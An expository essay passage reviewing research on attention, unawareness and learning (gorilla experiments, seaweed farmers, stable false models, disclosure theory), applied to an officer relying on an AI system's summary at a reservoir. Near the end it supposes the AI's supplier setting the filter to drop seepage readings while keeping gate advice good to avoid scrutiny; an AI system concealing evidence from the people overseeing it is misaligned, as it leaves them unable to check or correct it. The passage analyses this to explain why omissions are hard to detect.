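People working on one question can miss something obvious in the data in front of them, even when recognizing it takes no special knowledge. In a well-known psychology experiment, viewers of a short film counted how often a team passed a basketball, and about half failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walk into the middle of the game. Hardly anyone missed the gorilla when they simply watched the film.

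Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, tried something similar with data analysis. They gave students an invented dataset listing the body mass index of 1,786 people and the number of steps each took in one day. One group had three hypotheses to test: that men and women differed in their average number of steps, that women who walked more had a lower body mass index, and that men who walked more had a higher one. This group was also asked whether they could conclude anything else. The other group was asked only what they concluded from the data.

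Anyone who plotted steps against body mass index would see a picture of a gorilla waving. Testing the hypotheses did not require a plot, and many of the students who had hypotheses never made one. Only 5 of the 19 students with hypotheses found the gorilla, compared with 9 of the 14 without (odds ratio 4.8, P = 0.034, N = 33). Yanai and Lercher describe the students without hypotheses as almost five times more likely to find it, but that figure compares odds. The proportion who found it was about two and a half times as high (64% against 26%).

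### The argument over the gorilla

The study had only 33 students, and if one more student with hypotheses had found the gorilla, the result would have missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau reanalysed the data in Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX* and found the results about six times more likely if hypotheses make people miss the gorilla than if they make no difference. Someone who was undecided beforehand should therefore be about 86% confident that there is an effect, but very unsure how big it is. The students with hypotheses also had more work, so some may have run out of patience before making a plot.

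Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, object to the idea of looking at data without a hypothesis, because they think people always have some expectation of what might matter, just as people who go fishing have to choose a net. They also think the gorilla is a poor stand-in for a scientific discovery. A meteorologist has no reason to report a cloud shaped like a gorilla, and people would presumably find the animal if asked to look for it. They compare such experiments to a magician's misdirection.

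Yanai and Lercher, in *The data-hypothesis conversation*, answer that misdirection was what they wanted to test, and that they used the gorilla only to record who had plotted the data. They agree that an analyst needs a rich background of expectations to recognize anything as surprising. But they reserve the word "hypothesis" for an idea that someone has set out to test, and maintain that people can explore data without one. Felin and colleagues (2021), in *Data bias*, reply that the alternative to a blinding hypothesis is a better hypothesis.

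The gorilla mattered more than the comparison with a cloud suggests. Wagenmakers and Gronau point out that the gorilla invalidates any analysis of correlations in the data, so a student who calculated the correlations correctly and stopped there learned nothing about walking and weight.

Both sides accept that what people are looking for affects what they find, which is the point that matters for the reservoir. If Felin and colleagues are right, taking away the officer's question about the gates would not be enough, because the officer would need another question that led to the wall. A general invitation to look around may not provide one. The students with hypotheses had such an invitation, and most still missed the gorilla.

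Expectations also affect what people conclude from the same plot. In *Novel predictions arise from contradictions*, Yanai and Lercher showed 171 computer science students a plot of invented data on wealth and happiness. Richer people were less happy overall but happier within each age group, so a reader could find either trend. Of the 119 students who had expected wealth and happiness to rise together, 42 concluded that wealth leads to happiness, compared with only 7 of the other 52. The students already held these expectations, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

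### Experts miss things too

Trained professionals also overlook things while they search for something else. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Drew and colleagues (2013) asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules in CT scans. The last set of images contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, although more than half of those 20 had looked directly at it.

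Radiologists can also miss findings that, unlike the gorilla, matter to the patient. In another study in the same review, 33 of 50 radiologists looking for lung nodules failed to report a large breast mass in the scan. The mass was outside the chest wall, and they were searching inside it. Radiologists with more years of experience were no more likely to report the mass. Hults and colleagues caution that radiologists may always keep some attention free for incidental findings, so it is hard to say exactly why they missed this one.

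*Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 studies with 1,153 participants. On average, 62% of novices and 56% of experts missed the unexpected object, a difference that could be due to chance. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (Robson and Tangen, 2023) found that professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla in a fingerprint. Robson and Tangen think this is probably a sign of skill, because experts learn to filter out whatever the task does not require.

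An officer who gets very good at working the gates may therefore get no better at noticing the wall. Broad understanding lets people ask about something else, but these experiments suggest that they often don't use that understanding while busy with a task.

### Being unaware is different from being unsure

*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (Fritz and Lederman, 2015) distinguishes failing to attend to something from lacking the concepts to think of it. The radiologists knew what a breast mass was. Similarly, an officer who never considers a crack has probably just not attended to the possibility, since most people know that walls can crack. Someone who had never heard of seepage, however, might be unable to think of it. Economists and philosophers use "unawareness" for both. In either case the officer lacks a conception rather than information, as *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014)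 puts it, and so has nothing to assign a probability to.

Asking someone about a possibility makes them aware of it. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a doctor fifty years earlier who was unaware of the possibility of AIDS. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have realized immediately that she did not know. For the same reason, a manager cannot find out whether officers ever think of the wall by asking them about it.

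Economists usually represent what a person knows with a list of possible states of the world. The person knows whatever is true in every state they have not ruled out. Suppose the list contains "cracked wall" and "sound wall". An officer who considers both possible is uncertain, and one who has ruled out the crack is sure that the wall is sound. Neither description fits an officer who has never thought about whether the wall might be cracked.

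Some economists hoped that a looser version would work, in which people can fail to recognize their own ignorance. Dekel and colleagues proved that it does not, given three conditions that seem hard to reject:

- An officer who is unaware of the crack does not know that there is a crack, and does not know that they do not know.
- An officer can never know that they are unaware of the crack in particular, because knowing this would bring the crack to mind.
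- An officer who is unaware of the crack is also unaware of being unaware of it.

The models also normally assume that a person knows everything that is true in every state on the list. Suppose an officer is unaware of the crack, and call this fact U. The officer must also be unaware of U. A person who is unaware of something does not know that they do not know it, so the officer does not know that they do not know U. But nobody in the officer's position can ever know U, so "the officer does not know U" is true in every state. By the assumption above, the officer therefore knows that they do not know U. This is a contradiction, so in such a model the officer cannot be unaware of the crack or of anything else.

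It does not help much to weaken the assumption so that people only have to know obvious truths about things they are aware of, such as "if the wall is cracked, it is cracked". Dekel and colleagues show that an officer who was unaware of one thing would then have to be unaware of everything and know nothing.

They trace the trouble to using one list of states to describe both how the world might be and how the officer thinks it might be. If the officer has never thought of a crack, the states in the officer's mind should not specify whether the wall is cracked or sound.

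Fritz and Lederman point out that the proof applies the three conditions to every state, including those that appear in a model only to describe what a person imagines. They construct a standard model with three states in which the conditions hold where they need to and the person is still unaware of something. *On the state-space model of unawareness* (Rathke, 2023) instead revises the assumption that people know whatever is true in every state. So the title of the 1998 paper probably claims too much. But anyone who writes a complete list of possibilities and treats it as the officer's own still assumes that the officer has thought of them all.

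### What changes when someone thinks of the wall

Schipper describes a model by Li (2009) that treats awareness as the set of yes-or-no questions a person has in mind. An officer whose only question is "will there be heavy rain?" distinguishes two states. If a colleague mentions the wall, the officer can also ask "is the wall cracked?" and now distinguishes the four states in the earlier table of costs.

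Unlike a forecast, which reduces the number of possibilities, becoming aware of a new one increases it. Thinking of a crack gives the officer more to be unsure about, but also makes the officer much more likely to think of sending an engineer.

People can suspect that they are missing something without knowing what it is, and sometimes another person can tell them. In one of Schipper's examples, the owner of a firm has in mind a lawsuit that might take $20 off a $100 share, while a potential buyer has in mind an innovation that might add $20. Neither has thought of the other's possibility, but each knows what the other has overlooked. Likewise, the dam engineer could know that the officer has not thought of the wall. The designers of the half page could know this too, if they had thought of the wall themselves.

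### Seaweed farmers and the size of their pods

In *Learning Through Noticing*, Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014) tested whether someone else could draw people's attention to a neglected choice. They ran a field experiment with seaweed farmers in Indonesia's Nusa Penida district, who had grown the crop for 18 years on average. The farmers cut raw seaweed into pieces called pods, tie these to lines in shallow water, and harvest them after five or six weeks. They have to choose pod size, spacing and much else.

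Hanna and colleagues surveyed 489 farmers. Almost all of them could state the distance between their lines, but 86% could not say how big their pods were, and 87% would not guess what size was best. Hanna and colleagues propose that the farmers did not think size was important enough to notice. They distinguish this from strict unawareness, because the farmers presumably knew that pods came in different sizes.

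They then ran trials on the plots of 117 randomly chosen farmers. For 65 of them, the researchers sorted the farmer's own pods into small, medium and large and planted each group on separate lines. For the other 52, they planted pods across a wider range of set weights and compared two spacings. The farmers saw or helped with the planting, weighing and harvesting, so they had access to all the results.

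Size turned out to matter. In the first set of trials, the median farmer could have raised income by an estimated 7% by always using the best of the sizes he was already cutting. In the second, the estimated gain from moving to the best weight was 38%. Both figures are projections from trial yields, and nobody measured later incomes. The farmers had noticed spacing, and 80% of them already used the better of the two spacings.

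Taking part in a trial did not detectably change how farmers cut their pods afterwards. The researchers then gave each farmer a simple table of returns from his own plot, with the best size highlighted, and talked him through it. Judging by a control group, the trial and table together raised the share of farmers who reported changing a technique two months later by about 16 percentage points. They also raised pod weight by about 7 grams, against an average of 106 grams at the start.

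The 7-gram estimate is shaky because it is significant only at the lenient 10% level, and not even at that level in one version of the analysis. The difference between the effects before and after the table is clearer for measured pod size (P = 0.003 in the main analysis), though not for what farmers reported. Every farmer in the trials also got a table, so some of the change might have been a delayed effect of the trial. Still, a lack of data is unlikely to explain farmers' choices in the years before the trials. A typical farmer's pods already varied by about 39 grams, a difference he could probably feel in his hand, and he could compare them at every harvest.

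Sending the officer all of the several hundred measurements might therefore achieve little. Hanna and colleagues give a formula for the chance that someone starts out dismissing at least one thing that matters. Suppose each of 300 measurements has a 10% chance of being important, and the officer recognizes an important one 90% of the time. The chance of dismissing at least one important measurement is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. With ten measurements, the chance is under 10%. Experience may not correct the mistake, because people who ignore a measurement also miss the evidence that it matters.

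The farmers' table was a decision-sufficient explanation. In the model that Hanna and colleagues use, a farmer with such a summary chooses pod size as well as he would if he remembered every pod perfectly. The table was much shorter than the raw results, and it got farmers to reconsider a choice that most of them had been making without thinking. So a brief, focused explanation can raise questions about a decision as well as prevent them.

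But somebody had to think of pod size before making the table. Hanna and colleagues became interested in it partly because few farmers elsewhere in Indonesia had followed aid organizations' advice about it. They also say that the tide, the temperature and how tightly farmers attach the pods might affect the harvest, but they did not test these. A farmer could follow the table exactly and never wonder whether he was tying his pods too tightly.

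## How a wrong model survives on decision-relevant evidence

The seaweed farmers could have learned about pod size from any harvest, but they saw no reason to look. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues offer a general theory of such mistakes, in which people have channelled attention, noticing only what their current model makes useful for choosing. They can still discover a mistake through incidental learning, when evidence they gathered for another purpose doesn't fit their model. The theory distinguishes the mistakes people discover this way from those that can last indefinitely. A decision-sufficient explanation contains much the same evidence these people would have selected themselves, so it may leave the same mistakes undiscovered.

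### A medicine that does nothing

The main example is a patient who buys a cold medicine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all colds end quickly whether or not the patient takes the medicine. A quick recovery is worth 10 to the patient and the medicine costs 2. The patient is certain that only 20% of untreated colds end quickly, but does not know how well the medicine works.

On this view of colds, the medicine is worth buying if more than 40% of treated colds end quickly, because the extra 20 percentage points are worth 2. The patient therefore tracks treated colds and correctly learns that half of them end quickly.

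| | Chance of quick recovery | Average value, less the cost |
|---|---|---|
| With the medicine | 0.5 | 3 |
| Without it, as the patient believes | 0.2 | 2 |
| Without it, in fact | 0.5 | 5 |

The patient perceives a gain of 1 per cold but actually loses 2. Treated colds go just as expected, so they never reveal the mistake.

Data on untreated colds would soon expose the wrong model. If 10 out of 20 untreated colds ended quickly, that result would be about 87 times as likely with a true rate of 50% as with a rate of 20%. With 50 out of 100, it would be about five billion times as likely. The patient could collect this data by watching a friend who never takes the medicine, but sees no point in checking something they think they already know.

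A patient with a smaller error would do better. Someone certain that 35% of untreated colds end quickly would want 55% of treated colds to do so, see that only 50% do, and stop buying the medicine. That patient's belief is also false and may also last, but it does no harm in this decision.

### When an error counts as stable

In the general version, a person faces a decision many times. Each time they get some information, act, and can then see what happened and what the other options would have brought. They can also look up anything from the past. They reason correctly from whatever they notice, and their only mistake is a starting model that assigns the truth zero probability. With full attention they would eventually discover any mistake that the data can reveal, so if they never discover such a mistake, it is because they did not pay attention to the data that would reveal it.

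For the patient, keeping track of treated colds is a *sufficient attentional strategy* in the sense defined earlier, because the patient expects to do no better by noticing more. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues add two further terms:

- A sufficient strategy is *minimal* if the person could not notice any less without expecting to do worse.
- An error is *attentionally stable* if the person has a sufficient strategy under which the things they notice never become overwhelmingly less likely on their own model than on the true one.

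To make the last definition exact, write n for everything the person has noticed so far, and consider the ratio

P(n | the person's model) / P(n | the true model)

The error is unstable if there is some chance that this ratio keeps falling towards zero as evidence accumulates. If the patient tracked untreated colds, the ratio would fall by about a third with every two colds. If the patient tracks only treated colds, the ratio never falls below the probability the patient initially assigned to the medicine's true success rate.

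This definition can overstate how easily people discover that their model is wrong, because it compares their model with the truth. People are often unaware of the right model, so they can't notice how much better it fits. The theory also doesn't specify what people believe after they give up a wrong model, and they may adopt another wrong one.

### Noticing only what to do

A person with a minimal strategy never has to notice an event they thought impossible (Proposition 1 in the paper). Suppose the patient is sure that untreated colds never end quickly, and then a friend recovers quickly without treatment. This contradicts the patient's belief, but the patient expects no benefit from telling quick untreated recoveries apart from slow ones, so a minimal strategy treats them alike.

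Proposition 2, mentioned earlier, shows that noticing only the best actions can be enough. It also gives a simple test, which is whether the record of best actions alone would eventually seem too unlikely under the person's model. Someone who believes in a miracle cure for baldness will eventually be surprised that they are still buying it instead of shampoo. Someone who believes in a cold cure doesn't get this surprise, because colds always end. Similarly, a gym member can ask every day "do I want to go?" without asking "if not, why not?", and may never learn how weak their self-control is.

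A bagel seller studied by the economist Steven Levitt fits this pattern. The seller baked sensible quantities but kept charging the wrong prices, and Levitt found the mistake in the seller's own records. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues suggest that a seller who adds up profits, for instance to pay tax, will notice a wrong forecast of sales at the current price. But a wrong forecast of sales at some other price does not affect those profits.

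People with a broader task are more likely to notice that their model is wrong. In another of the paper's examples, a company's earnings move at random, but a stock analyst believes they alternate between trending and reversing phases. An analyst who only has to recommend "buy" or "sell" can ignore most of the earnings history. One who also has to predict the next figure must track that history closely, and is more likely to find that it does not fit the phases.

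An officer who reads "release" or "hold" is in the same position as the analyst who only makes recommendations. If the officer also had to predict each morning's lake level from the old survey, the predictions would tend to be too low after heavy rain, because silt on the bottom makes the lake fill sooner than the survey implies. The officer would then have a reason to doubt the survey, even though working the gates doesn't require predicting the level.

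### How a true fact can prevent a discovery

Proposition 3 is about people who learn a true fact in advance. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a bagel seller can charge $1 or $2 and thinks demand is either low or high.

| | Customers who buy at $1 | Customers who buy at $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low demand, as the seller pictures it | 50% | 20% |
| High demand, as the seller pictures it | 70% | 60% |
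| What customers actually do | 50% | 40% |

If demand is low, the seller expects to take in 50 cents per customer at $1 and 40 cents at $2, so $1 seems better. If demand is high, $2 seems better. In fact $2 is better, because it brings in 80 cents per customer.

A seller who does not know whether demand is low or high has to compare sales at both prices, perhaps by using old records or watching a rival. The 40% who buy at $2 match neither possibility, so the seller learns that something is wrong. Now suppose someone truthfully tells the seller that demand is low. The seller charges $1, half the customers buy as expected, and the seller has no reason to look at sales at $2. Learning the true fact costs the seller 30 cents per customer, because $2 would have brought in more revenue.

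This happens when people learn in advance something they would have worked out for themselves. A true fact that contradicts what they would have concluded can have the opposite effect. A seller who thinks that customers' tastes keep changing can explain almost any sales figures that way. If the seller learns that tastes are constant, that explanation is ruled out, and the odd figures at $2 become hard to ignore.

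So an accurate half page can still help an error go unnoticed. Each true fact on it may be one the officer would otherwise have had to work out, and working it out might have exposed a mistake about something else. Outsiders can have an advantage for the same reason, since they know less and so have more to check.

### Which errors last

Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues also ask which errors can last whatever the person's goal, as long as the situation stays the same. These include being certain of something false, ruling out outcomes that do happen, and ignoring a factor that matters. People with some goals will discover other kinds of error. Someone who expects an oil to make them ten years younger will eventually notice that it never does, if they have a reason to keep track. Someone who thinks a useless sign predicts something may test it and find that it does not.

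They summarize the pattern by writing that "failing to ask a question is more stable than asking the question" with the wrong answers in mind. An officer who wonders how much seepage from the reservoir is normal, but has the wrong figure in mind, may look at the readings and be surprised, while one who thinks seepage is irrelevant has no reason to look.

Bigger errors can therefore be harder to discover than smaller ones. Suppose a worker believes they always claim travel expenses as soon as they get home. They never check, so they never learn how often they forget. A worker who knows they sometimes forget, but underestimates how often, may write "submit receipts" on a to-do list, find it still there a year later, and realize their mistake. Some errors can survive even when people have reasons to track every pattern they think possible. By Proposition 4, these most durable errors always involve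 ruling out some course of events that can actually occur.

Making the loss larger does not help the person discover the error either. Proposition 5 shows that any wrong model has some decision in which the error is both stable and harmful, and the loss can be as large as one likes. If we multiply all the amounts in the medicine example by 1,000, the patient sees a gain of 1,000 and loses 2,000, but still has no reason to check the untreated colds. The patient uses the wrong model to work out what checking is worth, so the real loss never enters the calculation. The proposition also shows that many wrong models also have some decision in which the error is harmless and the person is bound to discover it. For example, a person paid to recite the complete record would lose nothing from a wrong model but would see all the evidence against it.

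This goes against the common expectation that people will notice whatever matters most. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues cite evidence that investors with large portfolios would do better if they chose at random which assets to sell. Proposition 5 proves only that some suitable decision exists, not that serious errors are common. But it does mean that high stakes at the dam would not by themselves make an officer think of the wall.

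### Leaving the prices to an algorithm

People who hand a decision to an algorithm have even less reason to look at the evidence. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues imagine a ride-share firm whose customers pay little attention to cents, so $14.99 seems much cheaper to them than $15.00 (left-digit bias). The firm does not know this and uses a pricing algorithm that assumes demand falls smoothly as the price rises.

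Suppose 10,000 people would take a ride at $14.99. The algorithm predicts that 9,995 would take it at $15.00, which would raise revenue from $149,900 to $149,925, so it recommends $15.00. In fact only 9,700 people take the ride at that price, and revenue falls to $145,500, a loss of $4,400.

The sales data contain the sudden drop at $15.00. If the firm's staff had to study demand themselves to set each price, they might find it. With the algorithm, they need to notice only that they are still using it, which fits their model. The first part of Proposition 6 generalizes the example. Whenever a person can choose an option that carries out the best strategy according to their own model, they have a sufficient strategy under which their error is stable. Some people who delegate may still discover their error because they look at more than they think they need to.

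Keeping all the firm's data where staff can consult it makes no difference to whether an error can be stable (Proposition 6, second part). If staff thought something in the archive would improve their decisions, their way of noticing would not have been sufficient. If they think everything in it is useless, they won't open it.

An archive can make people with imperfect memories less likely to discover that their model is wrong. Suppose a manager gives an employee important work whenever the employee has succeeded more than half the time. The manager believes the employee's success rate is between 40% and 60%, but it is 90%. A manager without records has to keep a running count for future decisions, and will see from the count that the rate is too high to fit this belief. A manager with a good database can just check each morning whether the rate is above half. The answer is almost always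 yes, which would not surprise someone who thought the rate might be 60%.

### Two hundred rounds of feedback

Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, tested whether knowing true facts can stop people from learning. They gave students a problem in which 15 of 100 projects are successes, 85 are failures, and a test gives the right result 80% of the time. They asked how likely a randomly chosen project is to be a success if it tests positive.

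On average, 12 of the 15 successes test positive, and so do 17 of the 85 failures. The chance that a positive test indicates a success is therefore 12 out of 29, or about 41%. Many people say 80%, which ignores how rare successes are, a mistake called base-rate neglect.

Half of the 128 students knew the two figures, 15% and 80%. The other half knew only that some projects succeed and others fail, and had to learn from results. Everyone went through 200 rounds, and after each one they saw the test result and whether the project was a success. A list of past results stayed on the screen. Students could earn more by answering accurately.

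In the first round, the students who knew the figures gave an average answer of 64%, and 56% of them ignored the base rate completely. After 200 rounds, their average answer was still 54%, while the group without the figures had reached 46%. Esponda and colleagues then ran variations with other participants.

| What students knew | Average answer after 200 rounds (correct answer: 41%) |
|---|---|
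| The figures | 54% |
| No figures | 46% |
| The figures, and that their first answer was wrong | 43% |
| The figures, with results in a running summary table | 44% |
| No figures, with results in a running summary table | 41% |

The students who began by ignoring the base rate accounted for the gap between the first two groups. Those who knew the figures but began with some other answer ended up about as close to 41% as the students without figures. The students who ignored the base rate at first were also able to learn, since they did about as well as everyone else once they heard that their first answer was wrong, even though the message did not explain why.

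Another variation let students lock in their answers at any point and ignore the remaining rounds, although this did not let them go home sooner. Half of those with the figures chose to see more than 20 rounds, compared with 94% of those without them. This gap probably overstates how much overconfidence reduced attention, because someone who uses the figures well also needs fewer rounds. Students who avoided the mistake locked in their answers about as early as those who made it.

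To separate attention from stubbornness, Esponda and colleagues fitted a learning model to the answers. On the question about positive tests, students with the figures learned as if they had taken in 10% of the results, and students without them as if they had taken in 18%. The students with the figures also gave more weight to their first answers. By this estimate, the lower attention and the greater weight on first answers mattered about equally in the long run.

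The findings broadly agree with Proposition 3, since true information led people to learn less from experience. They also fit the result about archives, because every student had the full list of results on screen and many made little use of it. But the summary table helped a great deal, which suggests that the effort of adding up results also matters, though the theory assumes this effort is close to zero. The students also had to copy figures from the table every 20 rounds, so some of the improvement may have come from making them look at it.

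The students' mistake was also less fixed than the patient's. The average answer among students given the figures fell by 10 percentage points, and only 13% of them ignored the base rate completely in both the first and last rounds. The students had a correct description of the projects but combined its parts wrongly, whereas the patient with a cold has a false belief about the world.

Withholding the figures also hurt students' performance on a later problem. At the end of the main experiment, all the students saw clear summaries until almost everyone was close to the right answer. They then got a new problem in which everyone knew that 95 of 100 projects were successes and that the test was 85% reliable. Of the students who had worked without figures in the main experiment, 47% ignored the base rate, compared with 25% of those who had had them. Some of the second group had apparently learned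 why their first answer was wrong and could apply this to a new problem.

A separate experiment used a voting game to test whether the main result was limited to probabilities. Each participant and a computer voted for either a safe $6 or a gamble that paid $10 or nothing. The gamble went ahead only if both voted for it, and the computer voted for it only when it would pay $10. Voting for the gamble could therefore never earn a participant less than $6, but it looked risky. In the last round, 57% of the participants who knew the rules and payments in full voted for it, compared with 75% of those who did not have the numbers and had to learn from results.

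When Esponda and colleagues described the same game in a more complicated way, these proportions were 70% and 73%. With the complicated description, people who knew the full rules were less confident in their first answers and learned more. A simple explanation that seems to settle the matter may therefore discourage learning more than a confusing one does. But the complicated version still left 30% of people voting the wrong way, so this result is not a reason to give officers confusing half pages.

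### How certain a person has to be

The theory's most questionable assumption is that people assign zero probability to the truth. Few patients would call it impossible that half of all untreated colds end quickly. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on this assumption. In their model, a patient who gave the truth even a tiny probability would eventually discover it, because attention takes no effort and the patient keeps catching colds.

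They reply that zero may be a fair description of someone who has never considered an alternative. They pair this extreme assumption with one that works in the opposite direction, that people attend fully to anything they think might ever be useful. They intend the two together to represent people who have small doubts and for whom attention takes a little effort.

In the medicine example, suppose the patient gives a 1% chance to the truth about untreated colds and expects to catch 50 more colds. Learning the truth would save 2 per cold, or 100 in total. At a 1% chance, even an immediate and certain answer is worth only 1 to the patient, half the price of one dose. If keeping a record is more trouble than that, the patient will not do it. At a 10% chance, the answer would be worth 10, and the patient might well keep a record. So a wrong model can survive some doubt, but it becomes much less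 likely to survive as doubt grows.

In *Overprecision and (Ir)rational Inattention*, Bosch-Rosa, Bulutay and Kassner (2026) study a less extreme kind of confidence, in which people overestimate how accurate their beliefs are. In their model, this distorts the value people see in new information and increases the effect of attention costs. They tested the model in an experiment, and the Berlin School of Economics' *When Confidence Limits Attention* reports that people often ignore useful information partly because they are too confident in what they already believe. This supports the weaker claim that people check less when they feel sure, but it does not show that an error can last forever.

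### When an AI system decides what is relevant

The theory's results apply only partly to the reservoir, because in the theory people judge relevance with their own model, while at the reservoir an AI system judges it with a different one. Neither Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues nor Esponda and colleagues tested advice from an AI system, so what follows is an inference from their work.

The theory applies most directly when the person and the AI system share an error. The ride-share firm and its algorithm both assume smooth demand, so the recommended prices never surprise the firm. Similarly, if the officer learned the lake's volume from the same thirty-year-old survey that the AI system uses, the officer will see nothing wrong in a recommendation based on it. The officer and the system will agree every evening, and the officer may take this as a sign that both are right.

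An AI system with a better model could expose the person's error. Suppose the cold patient asks a system that can accurately predict how untreated colds go, and it unexpectedly advises against buying the medicine. If this keeps happening, the patient has to conclude that either the system or their own belief is wrong. The effect of the message in Esponda and colleagues' experiment suggests that people can learn a lot from being contradicted, at least when they trust the source and can then look at results for themselves.

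Proposition 6 does not rule this out, because it concerns an algorithm that does what is best according to the person's own model. But the patient has to see the advice and compare it with an expectation. If the system simply stopped ordering the medicine, the patient might never learn of the disagreement.

Even excellent advice exposes only the errors that change what a person should do. The patient who believes that 35% of untreated colds end quickly already avoids the medicine, so the system's recommendation agrees with the patient's view. Suppose this patient also runs a shop and has to plan for staff who catch colds. The false belief would lead them to expect too many long absences and hire too much cover, and advice about the medicine could be right every time without correcting it.

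The officer's mistake about the wall can survive in a similar way, as long as the wall's condition does not affect the choice about the gates. A better AI system would therefore correct the officer's mistakes about rain and river flow when they led to the wrong choice, but could leave the mistake about the wall uncorrected.

Sometimes the officer will be right and the AI system wrong. An officer who knows about the silt may expect "release" on a stormy night and be surprised to read "hold". The surprise could lead the officer to discover that the survey is outdated, but only if they worked out what to expect before accepting the recommendation.

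The theory may also be too optimistic about people who rely on a filter. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues admit that real people notice some things they have no use for, because those things are hard to ignore. An officer who walked along the dam every day might see a damp patch without looking for one. An officer who works from the half page could learn of the patch only if the AI system had judged it relevant.

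## Why the AI filter's omissions are hard to see

The officer can catch a wrong lake level in the half page by walking to the gauge. But if the half page leaves out the notice about scaffolding in the riverbed, it gives the officer nothing to check against the river. To find the omission, the officer would have to search everything the AI system received without knowing what to look for, which is the work the half page is meant to save.

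The scaffolding notice is missing because of a ranking error, since the system classed the works with road traffic.

A wrong model of the decision can also cause an omission. Suppose the designers assumed that the wall can hold a full lake in any condition. The system then leaves seepage out of its calculation about the gates, however fast the seepage rises. In the earlier example, holding water on a dry evening was 10 better than releasing it. If a crack means that holding puts an extra 15 at risk, the officer should release, but the system still recommends holding and omits the seepage. Its ranking follows correctly from its model, so a better ranking method would not help. Ji notes that designers make discretionary choices when they turn a problem into targets and categories, and such a choice can exclude the wall's condition from the model before any ranking starts.

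Or the omission may be deliberate. The company that supplies the AI system might also maintain the wall for a fixed fee and so have to pay for repairs itself. It could set the filter to drop the seepage readings, and the officer would see the same half page as if the designers had left them out by mistake.

Good results at the gates are only weak evidence that the filter isn't omitting something important. Suppose crews work in the riverbed on two evenings a year, and an officer who doesn't know they are there has a 30% chance of releasing water on each of those evenings. If the filter always drops notices about crews, there is still a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) that a year passes without a release while a crew is there. If the filter never drops them, that chance is 100%, so a year without trouble is only about twice as likely with the good filter. As long as the seepage is too slight to affect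 the gates, good results there are no evidence about it. A company that is hiding the readings also has a strong reason to keep its advice about the gates good, because a flood would bring investigators.

### When silence gives itself away

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that deliberate withholding should be self-defeating. Suppose the authority wants to buy a second dam from a mining company. The dam is worth 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 million dollars, depending on the state of its wall, and the authority considers these values equally likely. The company has an inspector's report, which it can show or withhold but cannot alter. The authority offers whatever it thinks the dam is worth.

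If companies never showed their reports, the authority would offer the average, 3 million. A company whose dam is worth 4 or 5 million would do better by showing its report. The authority can work this out, so it lowers its offer to companies that show nothing, which gives the company with the next most valuable dam a reason to show its report too.

| What a dam without a report might be worth | Average offer | Who gains by showing the report |
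|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 million | 3 million | Owners of dams worth 4 or 5 million |
| 1 to 3 million | 2 million | Owners of dams worth 3 million |
| 1 or 2 million | 1.5 million | Owners of dams worth 2 million |
| 1 million | 1 million | Nobody |

In the end, only the owner of the worst dam gains nothing by showing the report, so the authority should assume the worst about any company that withholds its report.

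Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2011), in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-Form Games*, reach the same result by assuming that both sides are cautious, meaning that they never completely rule out anything the other side might sensibly do. The owner of the best dam then proves its quality, because a vaguer statement risks a lower offer. Knowing this, the buyer concludes that a vague statement must come from someone with a worse dam, so the owner of the second-best dam has to prove its quality too, and so on down. Without the assumption of caution, the buyer could go on believing that a vague statement came from the owner of an excellent dam.

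Real people do not follow the argument all the way. In a simple laboratory game, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, found that people disclosed favourable private information and withheld less favourable information. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, describe earlier experiments in which receivers, who knew that there was something to disclose, stayed too optimistic about what they had not been told.

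### A buyer who has never thought of the wall

The argument fails completely if nobody at the authority has thought about the condition of the wall, which is unawareness rather than uncertainty. The authority takes a sound wall for granted and offers 5 million for any dam of this size. A company with a perfect report gains nothing by showing it, and any other company would lose money by showing its own, so they all keep quiet. The authority doesn't know that a report is missing, so it can't assume the worst, and it pays 5 million for dams that are worth 3 million on average.

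Heifetz and colleagues show that silence can persist even when both sides are cautious. In their example, a feature that the buyer has overlooked makes a good product better and a poor product worse. The seller of a good product points the feature out, but the seller of a poor one says nothing, so the buyer orders more than they would if they knew about it.

In their model, the buyer becomes aware of the feature even if the seller's certificate leaves open whether the product has it. So the line "Wall: no information" could be enough to prompt the authority to reason as in the table. But someone would have to think of the wall before adding that line to the form.

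Li and Schipper (2025), in *Disclosure under Unawareness*, tested this in the laboratory. A seller knew two features of a good, and the buyer was either uncertain about both or uncertain about one and unaware of the other. As the theory predicts, the information came out fully when buyers were aware of both features but not when they were unaware of one. The reason differed from the theory's, though. Some sellers naively mentioned the feature buyers were unaware of, which confused the buyers. The experiment therefore matches the predicted outcome but gives little support to the theory's explanation.

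Even an officer who fully understands seepage could not apply the argument to the half page, because it depends on someone choosing to withhold bad news. A ranking error or a wrong model can drop good and bad news alike. The filter also leaves out several hundred measurements every evening, nearly all of them harmless, so an officer who assumed the worst about each one would expect a disaster every night.

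### What AI summaries leave out

Research summaries are easy to check for omissions because anyone can compare them with the originals. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described whole categories of people instead of the people studied, put a past result in the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

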